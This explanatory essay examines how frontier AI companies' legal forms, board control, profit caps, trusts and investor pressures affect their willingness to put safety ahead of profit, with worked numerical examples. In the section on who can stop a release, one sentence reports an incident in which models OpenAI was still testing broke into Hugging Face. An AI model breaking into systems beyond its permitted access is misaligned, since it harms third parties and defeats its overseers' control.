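# Should frontier AI developers be reorganised around safe AGI?

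## What does it mean to organise an AI company around safe AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, although companies define it differently. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. In law, most large American companies exist to earn money for their shareholders. Some lawyers, researchers and company founders think this is an unsuitable basis for building AGI. They propose that frontier developers put safety ahead of returns and write this priority into their legal purpose, their owners' rights and how they pay and promote staff.

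OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to organise around safe AGI in some form. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) trace both companies' choices to the worry that a developer that looks only at profit will make unsafe decisions whenever those bring in more money. They also doubt that regulation is enough on its own, since officials know less than the engineers they oversee and a developer can move its research abroad. But they think it is still unclear whether the new structures discourage bad risks, and they warn that a reassuring structure could lead regulators to do less.

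### Building AGI and making it safe

People use "AGI-focused" both for companies that exist to build AGI and treat caution as a burden to minimise, and for companies that exist to make sure AGI is safe, whoever builds it. The two behave differently when the safer course is to stop, but on most days an observer could not tell them apart. Both hire the same researchers and buy the same chips, and a company that cares only about safety may still decide that it needs to be at the frontier to have any influence there.

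OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, describes the clause as a way to avoid a race in the last stage of development. Suppose a careful rival is a year away from AGI and OpenAI is fourteen months away. A company focused on building AGI would try to make up the two months, perhaps by cutting its testing. A company organised around safe AGI would instead close its own project and lend the rival its engineers, at great cost to its investors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, regards this promise as what separates OpenAI's mission from an ordinary AI company's, and has asked OpenAI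 to confirm that the promise still stands.

Advocates of reorganisation want a company that would close its AGI project if safety required it. It is hard to organise a company so that its leaders would do this while investors, staff and customers pressed them to carry on.

### Four things to check

Four features affect whether a company is organised around safe AGI: the purpose in its founding documents, who appoints and removes its directors, who receives the money, and who can stop a training run or a release.

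The stated purpose is the easiest to change and the weakest on its own. Under the Delaware Code, which governs a majority of large American companies, an ordinary corporation may give its purpose as "any lawful act or activity". A company with a mission states a narrower purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three such statements. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", OpenAI says it has a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and Anthropic promises to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. (A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors or trustees to act for someone else's interest or for a stated purpose.) These statements sound similar but differ greatly in legal weight. Anthropic's promise is in its certificate of incorporation, whereas Google DeepMind's is on a website and its parent, Alphabet, is a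 conventional for-profit company.

Companies also revise their purposes. Anthropic's 2021 certificate referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI has removed its commitment to safety from its mission statement, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. A purpose can also cover both kinds of AGI-focused company. Anthropic's commits it both to *develop* advanced AI and to be responsible about it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus for the company's 2026 share sale and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. He expects Anthropic to slow down only if the whole industry does. Directors could use the purpose clause either to defend that plan or to attack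 it.

Control of the board matters more. Directors hire and fire the chief executive, so whoever can replace the directors can, given time, reverse almost any decision. In an ordinary company, the shareholders have that power. Some AI companies instead give it to a mission guardian, a person or body not chosen by investors, with the power to put the company's mission above investors' returns. Appointing directors and removing them are separate powers. The nonprofit above OpenAI's business has the sole right to appoint the directors, but Not For Private Gain points out that it is not the only party that can remove them.

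Legal control can also fail in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within a week. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes his return to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to a workforce the company could not replace, although neither had a vote on the board.

Anyone who holds shares, whether an employee or an outside investor, has some reason to prefer an early release to a late one. A company can weaken this incentive by limiting what investors earn, giving a large stake to a charity, or barring the guardians of its mission from having a financial stake. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit received 26% of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the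 remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's chair (Taylor, 2025), presents the nonprofit's stake as a virtue because the better the company does, the more the nonprofit will have to spend on good works. But the stake also makes the nonprofit, which guards the mission, poorer whenever it holds the business back. Anthropic instead gave its guardian shares that carry votes but no financial return.

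Finally, there is the power to stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, or a release, which makes the model available to customers. If a body can block only releases, staff can still test and use the finished model inside the company. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, and directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety questions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes both terms from Delaware's attorney general. A veto over releases alone could not have prevented an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models it was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

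### The legal forms

A company's legal form partly determines how it stands on these four points. The main questions about each form are whom the directors serve, who can remove them, and who can sue them if they fail.

In an ordinary corporation, the directors serve the company and its shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that when safety and profit conflict, Delaware's norm is to put shareholders' returns first. But under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess informed decisions that directors made in good faith, so a cautious board can nearly always defend a delay as good for the company in the long run. The board has much less freedom when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought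 Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, his offer so far exceeded their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

An ordinary corporation's shareholders elect its directors and can vote them out. They can also bring a derivative suit, which is a claim against the directors on the company's behalf. Companies can weaken both powers. Founders often keep a class of shares with extra votes. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, requires a shareholder to own 3% of its stock before bringing a derivative suit. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* values that stake at roughly $37 billion.

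A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors serve its mission, and it may not distribute profits to private individuals. The board usually picks its own successors, so outsiders cannot vote it out, and there are no shareholders to sue it. The state's attorney general is the main enforcer, which is why OpenAI had to negotiate its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. One drawback is that a nonprofit cannot raise money by selling shares, and OpenAI turned to investors after donations fell short. Another is that a board with so little oversight may misread its mission for years, or serve itself, before an official steps in.

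#### The public benefit corporation

Delaware's lawmakers created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013, as Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, recount. It is a for-profit company with an extra duty. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors must manage the business in a way that balances three things:

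- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit that the company has named in its certificate of incorporation.

The section does not rank the three or set weights for them. A board may be balancing whether it gives safety 90% of the weight or 10%. The bar is very low, since directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365, directors also owe no duty to any person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an AI model may therefore have an ordinary claim for damages, but cannot sue the board for failing to balance.

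Only shareholders can do that, and only fairly large ones. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), 2% of the company would be $30 billion. The $2 million alternative is about 24,100 shares at the offer price, which a modest pension fund could afford. OpenAI's business comes under the full 2% rule until it lists. That is about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), a threshold that the nonprofit, with 26%, and Microsoft, with 27%, would easily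 meet but few other holders could.

A lower threshold helps investors who think the board too cautious as well as those who think it reckless. Both can sue under the same section, because the balance includes stockholders' financial interests. Even a successful suit would cost the directors little. Delaware allows a corporation to excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Section 365 treats a failure to balance as excusable unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise.

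In other respects ordinary corporate law applies to a PBC, so shareholders elect and remove the directors unless the company arranges something else. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders and by standards the board chooses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can treat the public benefit as a pretext with little fear of being stopped, and they call the status a fig leaf. That seems right about a board that wants to maximise profit. But the form is useful to a board that already wants to be careful, because it gives directors better grounds to turn down a high offer from a buyer they distrust, though nothing forces them to. Gadinis thinks the public benefit charter is meant to avoid exactly the situation in his Twitter case.

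#### Capped-profit companies and purpose trusts

A capped-profit company is a for-profit company whose investors agree by contract to earn only up to a fixed multiple of their money, with the rest going to a nonprofit. No statute creates this form. OpenAI used it from 2019 until its restructuring, through a Delaware limited liability company. The nonprofit's board had the final say over the business and served the nonprofit's mission. Investors could not remove the board because it chose its own members. They could sue over their contracts, but enforcing the mission was up to the attorneys general, as with any charity. Of all the forms, this one most directly changes who receives the money, but only if the company becomes valuable enough for investors to reach the cap.

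In a purpose trust, trustees hold property to serve an aim rather than to benefit named people. If the property is shares with the right to elect directors, the trustees can guard a company's mission. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's main innovation was to add such a body to the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. The trustees serve the trust's purpose, but the directors they elect have the same duty to balance interests as any other PBC director.

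The rules for removing or suing the trustees are harder to generalise about, because they depend so much on the document that sets up the trust. No named person benefits from a purpose trust, so that document normally has to say who may enforce it. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). At that date, outsiders could only guess who had the right to sue the trustees.

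### Where five developers stood in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, each with a mission guardian. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the trust elects a majority of the board, while a single share owned by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The other three developers belong to ordinary corporations, but outside shareholders do not necessarily control those either. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and Musk controls a class of shares with the right to elect most of SpaceX's board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026). The National Law Review reports that he has 85.1% of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) likens Anthropic's share classes to those at Meta and SpaceX. A founder with most of the votes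 can be more careful than investors would like, but at Meta or SpaceX no public benefit purpose obliges him even to consider being more careful.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects most of the board | Who receives the profits | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The nonprofit, which appoints every director | All shareholders in proportion, including the nonprofit | Management, the board, or the nonprofit's safety committee |
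| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | The trust | Shareholders; nothing for the trust | Management or the board |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders, with extra votes for the founders' shares | Alphabet's shareholders | Management or Alphabet's board |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk | SpaceX's shareholders | Management or SpaceX's board |
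| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, with most votes held by Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders | Management or the board |

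## Why might an ordinary company spend too little on safety?

Supporters of restructuring argue that even honest, prudent directors who calculate correctly will turn down some safety work that is worth more than it costs, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, such as a factory's smoke. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as "one giant negative externality", since a disastrous model would threaten everyone, whichever company built it.

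The argument has three premises:

1. Much of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on people who neither own the developer nor do business with it.
2. The developer would pay for only part of that harm.
3. Directors chosen by investors give weight mainly to the part the company pays.

If all three hold, an ordinary company will sometimes skip a precaution that society would want. The case for restructuring also assumes that regulation alone would not fix this. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) gives two reasons for that assumption from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about companies in general. The first is that governments cannot write rules that make companies pay for all the harm they do. The second is that avoiding a harm is often cheaper than cleaning it up, as with coal smoke. With AI, withdrawing a faulty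 model does not undo a cyberattack that somebody has already carried out with it.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second holds partly because limited liability means shareholders lose at most what they invested, and partly because it is hard to prove which model harmed whom. Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of the gap between a company's own losses and the harm to everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe only as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the erosion of workers' skills. Chakravorti wants the company to file a second document on the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is meant to warn investors, so this one is weak evidence of how Anthropic's directors make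 decisions.

The third premise is the most doubtful. An accident that killed everyone would kill the directors too, and a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on the rest if one of them wrecked the economy. Hart and Zingales also think that shareholders care about harm when they feel responsible for it. These reasons for restraint are real but weaker than they seem. A director's own life is only one of the eight billion at risk, so self-interest reflects very little of the total harm. Small shareholders have too few votes to feel very responsible for what a company does.

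### An invented example

Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and its safety staff want three more months to test it. The delay would cost the company $2 billion in profit and cut the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.4%. Such an accident would do $500 billion of harm, of which the company would pay $20 billion.

| | Society | The company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm paid for if the accident happens | $500 billion | $20 billion |
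| Value of cutting the chance by 0.6 percentage points | $3 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Result of waiting | Gain of $1 billion | Loss of $1.88 billion |

Directors who counted only the company's money would release the model now. They would change their minds only if the company had to pay for two-thirds of the harm, or about $333 billion.

These sums leave out the users, who would lose three months of a useful product. McDonnell and Rozenshtein stress that AI also has large positive externalities, such as higher productivity and faster innovation. If the delay cost users more than $1 billion, it would be a mistake for society too. But some of the company's lost profit would probably go to its rivals, so the delay would cost society less than it cost the company. The premises therefore show only that a company's accounts are a poor guide to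 which delays are worthwhile, not that every delay is.

### What each part of the proposal would change

A public benefit purpose would allow the directors to delay releasing the model but would not require it, because the law doesn't set how much weight they must give to outsiders' interests relative to shareholders'. Delay is the better choice only if the directors count each dollar of the $480 billion of harm to outsiders as at least 65 cents of shareholders' money. A board that counted each dollar as 50 cents could lawfully release the model.

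Changing who appoints the directors would have a larger effect. If a mission guardian with no shares picked directors who cared equally about everyone's losses, those directors would wait. But they would have to get the risk about right, and the estimates of 1% and 0.4% would come from the company's own staff. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, separates conflicts of interest from competence. Independent directors have less reason to ignore a danger, but they may be worse at spotting it than founders who know the technology. If the independent directors thought the extra testing would cut the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, they would value it at $1.5 billion and release the model.

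Changing who receives the money might not make the company any more willing to wait. A charity that owned shares, as OpenAI's nonprofit does, would still lose money by waiting. Investors whose profits were capped would be indifferent to the delay if the company were already earning more than they could keep, because the nonprofit would bear the $2 billion loss. Below the cap, investors would still object.

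A cap on payouts can turn investors against safety work that raises a company's expected value. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal shareholders. A safety feature has an even chance of raising its value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. An ordinary shareholder gains $2.5 million on average, so he votes for the feature. A shareholder whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5 million if it falls, so he votes against it. Weiss adds that a cap has little effect on investors who want something other than dividends, such as early access to the technology or a customer for their data centres.

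A safety committee with the power to stop a release would stop this one if its members counted the harm to outsiders and management could not replace them. If the chief executive appointed them, they would probably make the same decision as he would. On these figures, control of the board or an independent veto would change the decision, but a new purpose or a new division of the profits might not.

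### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Even a board that votes to wait needs other people to go along with it. Mission drift happens when the pursuit of profit gradually replaces a company's stated purpose. Hart and Zingales call it "amoral drift" and describe how it happens at listed companies. A bidder who plans to drop the company's scruples can offer more for its shares. Each shareholder knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, so they sell even if they would prefer the company to keep its scruples. Directors who expect such a bid drop the scruples themselves to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares, so they may drift even without a bidder.

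The usual defences reduce shareholders' power, for example by giving founders extra votes or letting a board choose its own successors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic used these defences against the wrong people, because the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", indispensable staff and suppliers who also own shares.

Employees on a salary have good reason to prefer a cautious employer, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. Employees with shares also gain a lot if the gamble succeeds, and AI researchers who can easily find other work lose little if it fails. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so an employee's holding had nearly tripled in value. In the invented example, if 2,000 employees owned a quarter of the company,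 the three-month delay would cost them about $235,000 each. Some would still support the delay, but the board could hardly count on their support.

Suppliers can put a different kind of pressure on a company. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was probably credit for cloud computing, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Ordinary shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares or sue, but staff can leave together and a supplier can withhold computing power. OpenAI's board had reason to fear both when it dismissed Altman in 2023. The Harvard chapter concedes that its account of that week is partly speculation, and staff may have backed Altman out of loyalty as well as for money. But the chapter's legal point, that the public benefit form protects directors against shareholders' lawsuits but doesn't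 stop employees from resigning, does not depend on their motives.

Startups pay in shares largely because they are short of cash. The chapter considers two alternatives to ordinary share awards. A company could give staff more shares when it met safety goals, though somebody would have to measure safety, and an award that pays out after three years would miss harms that take a decade to appear. Or it could borrow money to pay staff in cash. Scholars have proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if it abandons its mission. Under either arrangement, abandoning those goals would cost the existing shareholders money. But few lenders want either, and frontier developers need a great deal of money.

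### Investors who pay in instalments

Weiss thinks formal control matters less than the power to cut off funding. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, usually pay in stages, and a startup that has nearly spent its latest instalment is in a poor position to refuse their requests. It can look for other investors, but they will wonder why the existing ones have stopped paying.

An investor's threat to shut a company down can defeat even a guardian who cares only about society. In Weiss's example, such a guardian controls a startup whose product would be worth 10 units more to society with an added safety feature. The investor does not care about that benefit and threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the product without the feature is worth −5 to society, the guardian lets the company close, and society loses a product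 that would have been worth 5 with the feature. If the product without the feature is worth 5, the guardian can give in and release it in good faith, since 5 is better than nothing, but society loses the 10 units the feature would have added.

Weiss concludes that only a fanatic about safety could resist this pressure completely, and that a fanatic would do harm in other ways. That seems too pessimistic, because the example assumes the investor would carry out the threat. An investor who shuts the company down loses the money already invested, and would often do better to wait for the safer product. A guardian with a reputation for refusing threats might therefore receive fewer of them. The pressure is most dangerous when the investor has a better use for the next instalment.

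OpenAI took money on terms of this kind in 2025. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a first payment of $10 billion in April, including money from co-investors. A second payment of up to $30 billion would follow if OpenAI changed how it divided its profits by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise the second payment would be $10 billion. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, bringing its stake to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had announced plans to restructure before this deal, so SoftBank did not force the idea on it. But under these terms, OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion of investment if the nonprofit's board or the attorneys general left the old structure in place.

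Anthropic has similar arrangements with the companies that supply its computing power. In 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, tied to "certain commercial milestones". Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google, which is also a rival of Anthropic, invested $10 billion and will add $30 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Up to $50 billion of this $65 billion therefore depends on Anthropic's performance. A long pause for safety could make some of those targets harder to meet.

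A company that does not need new money has more freedom. One practitioner interviewed for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) said that startups between funding rounds feel less pressure to satisfy investors. That is one person's view, but it fits Weiss's account. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 gave it another source of cash, which should weaken Amazon's and Google's influence. The sale also brought in the scattered shareholders Hart and Zingales had in mind, although those shareholders cannot take control of the board from Anthropic's trust by selling to a bidder.

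#### Can only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some critics go further and argue that no frontier developer can put safety ahead of profit for long. Only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for the computing power needed to train the most capable models, and they will not spend billions on a model that the developer might never release, for the public's sake. If one developer holds back, these funders can support another, which may well hire the first one's researchers. On this view, every developer that remains at the frontier behaves like a profit-maximiser, regardless of its charter, and keeps a safety-minded structure only until it reduces profit.

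An untested structure does prove little, as the argument says. But the argument also assumes that investors can always dictate terms, and sometimes they compete to invest. Weiss notes that Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the industry benchmark, and that investors will overlook very unusual terms to back a famous team. A developer in that position can accept some delays that its investors dislike. Weiss also observes that investors gained bargaining power over OpenAI as it needed more money. Investors' leverage therefore depends on how badly a company needs their money, and "only profit-maximisers survive" is too strong. It is more accurate to say that a developer can put safety first up to a point, and that nobody outside the company knows where that point is.

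### Could a company be careful without a new structure?

Weiss thinks an ordinary corporation already allows its directors to take safety seriously. The business judgment rule protects them, and venture capitalists seldom sue founders anyway, because other founders would hear about it. An ordinary corporation can also give a safety body a veto through its charter or a contract with its shareholders.

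This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a company must become a public benefit corporation before its board can be careful. It does not answer the externalities argument, which is about what directors want to do rather than what courts will let them do. In the invented example, no judge would punish the board for waiting, but the company would still be $1.88 billion better off if it released the model. The veto is more promising, but a company that grants one has changed who controls its decisions, which is most of what supporters of restructuring ask for.

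Others reply that safety is profitable, because customers want models that follow instructions, and accidents bring lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators. Anthropic, which has built its reputation on caution, is the obvious example. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company*, and it was outselling Google's Gemini among businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that by June the company had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup.

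This shows that a company known for caution can prosper, though it is harder to say how much of the money came from caution rather than from a very good coding product. Anthropic has also lost customers because of its caution. In February 2026 it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

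The business case for safety is strongest for faults that customers notice, such as a model that deletes files. It is weaker for a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening, since 99 times out of 100 the careless company will look just as safe as the careful one. In the invented example, a reputation for care would have to bring in another $1.88 billion to cover the cost of the delay.

The most direct alternative is to make the company legally responsible for the full $500 billion loss. The delay would then be worth $3 billion to it, and directors who cared only about profit would wait. Insurance could have the same effect. An insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge at least $5 billion for a 1% risk and $2 billion for a 0.4% risk, so the delay would save the company $3 billion in premiums, which is more than the delay would cost. This approach has a clear advantage over restructuring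 because it would work on every developer in the country, including those whose owners have no interest in a mission.

But a company cannot pay out more than it has, and its shares would be worth much less after a catastrophe. There is not enough insurance either. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that "no single insurer", and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers would cover only $100 billion and the company paid nothing beyond that, the delay would save it $0.6 billion, so it would release the model without delay. Liability and insurance work well for accidents a company can afford, but badly for the catastrophes that lead people to propose restructuring.

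## How did OpenAI's profit cap work, and why was it dropped?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, but within two years its founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI, because the most capable systems needed huge amounts of computing power. In August and September 2017, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever spent six weeks arguing about how to raise the money. Local News Matters' *Trial reaches halfway mark*, which follows the testimony in Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, says their ideas included turning the nonprofit into an ordinary company, giving it a for-profit subsidiary, combining it with Musk's car company, Tesla, and selling a new cryptocurrency. The other three wanted a subsidiary in which the founders held shares. Musk blocked this plan because it would not give him majority control, and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit because the four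 could not agree on anything else.

Musk left the board in February 2018. By OpenAI's account, donors had pledged $1 billion but only about $130 million arrived, according to *Non-profit motives*, a 2023 article from The Economist. When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard in March 2018 that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm, he wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine they had funded an open research effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". GeekWire, a technology news site that read more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, published the email.

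OpenAI set up its commercial arm in March 2019 as a partnership called OpenAI LP. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission. It therefore designed a new structure, which it called a capped-profit company.

### The terms of 2019

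The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the profits but do not manage the business. Each signed papers that opened with a large purple box warning that the company's duty to its Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake at one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about paying out profits.

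Under the cap, first-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each partner and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff, so by its own forecast most of the money would go to the nonprofit. Investors had no set date for payment, because the company could reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI.

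OpenAI defended the 100-fold cap on returns as matching the risks. An investor who thought the company had a one in a hundred chance of succeeding would only break even, on average, with a 100-fold return. That is a fair defence of the first round, when OpenAI had about 100 employees and no commercial products.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, after the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. The deal also gave Microsoft approval rights over what the contract called "Major Decisions", such as changing the company's structure, distributing profits, merging or dissolving. These needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire describes. Microsoft could therefore stop the nonprofit from restructuring the company,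 though it had no say over what OpenAI built or whom it employed. OpenAI's public announcement, four months before the deal, doesn't mention this veto.

#### What would happen when OpenAI built AGI

Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology covered only systems short of AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which it defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* takes both terms from OpenAI's description of its structure. Brockman told Fortune that even before then, OpenAI could refuse to license a technology if licensing it went against the mission.

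As written, this clause was a stronger protection than the cap. The cap would matter only after investors had made enormous profits, whereas the board could withhold the most powerful systems from its largest investor as soon as it judged that they were AGI. But that investor was also the supplier OpenAI most needed, and declaring AGI would have started a fight with it. The test for AGI may also have changed. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* relays a December 2024 report that the two companies had agreed on a financial measure of AGI. If that is right, a system could have outperformed people at most work and still not counted as AGI until it earned enough. The board never used the clause, and since October 2025 an independent panel has had to verify any declaration.

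### How the cap changed

About a week before the 2019 deal, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues that she did not find the cap "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She said that in dollars it was larger than 90% of public companies. She also expected Microsoft to make its money mainly by selling cloud computing to OpenAI. The cap would not limit that income, because OpenAI would be paying for a service rather than paying a return to an investor.

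Later investors got lower multiples, as OpenAI had said they would. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. A Microsoft memo that Musk's lawyers produced at the trial fits this. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told its board to expect $92 billion from a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times as much. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the figure as a target.

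But OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would go up by 20% a year from 2025, and the LessWrong post noted that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At the trial, a footnote in Smith's memo showed the same increase, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the memo's figures, according to GeekWire. At that rate, Microsoft's $92 billion cap would grow to about $190 billion after four years and $570 billion after ten.

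A cap that rises by 20% a year does little to limit a patient investor. An investor who is below the cap when the increases start will never reach it if the investment then grows by less than 20% a year. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI had told the public to expect tighter caps over time. This change loosened them, and people outside the company learned of it from the press.

### A simplified example

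Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company that caps their returns at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit gets only what is left after they have received $1 trillion. This model is simplified, since OpenAI's real structure had many different caps. The table compares the model with the uncapped 26% stake that replaced those caps.

| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's money under the cap | Nonprofit's money from a 26% stake |
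| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements are equal when the investors' $1 trillion is 74% of total payouts, leaving the other 26%. Total payouts are then $1 trillion divided by 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion, well above OpenAI's 2026 valuation.

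The cap would have protected the public if OpenAI had taken a large part of the world's wealth, but it would have given the public nothing if OpenAI had become merely one of the most successful companies in history. The nonprofit's 26% stake gives it money to spend whenever the business makes a profit, but other shareholders keep nearly three-quarters of even the most extreme fortune.

The level of the cap matters as much as having one. With a sevenfold cap, closer to Microsoft's, investors in the example would stop at $70 billion, and the nonprofit would get more than from a 26% stake once total payouts passed $95 billion. If the cap rose 20% a year for ten years, that threshold would rise to about $590 billion. Under the original 100-fold cap, the same increases would let investors keep the first $6.2 trillion, and the nonprofit would get nothing in any row of the table.

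#### Why it hardly affected daily decisions

Until returns reached the cap, every extra dollar went to investors and staff. Suppose a month of further safety testing costs the company $1 billion. Under the cap, investors and staff would lose all of it. Under the arrangement that replaced the cap, which gives the nonprofit a 26% stake, they would lose $740 million and the nonprofit would lose the rest. The cap therefore gave investors and staff slightly more reason to hurry. But it gave the nonprofit's board less financial reason to hurry, because a board that expected no money from ordinary success would lose none by ordering a delay.

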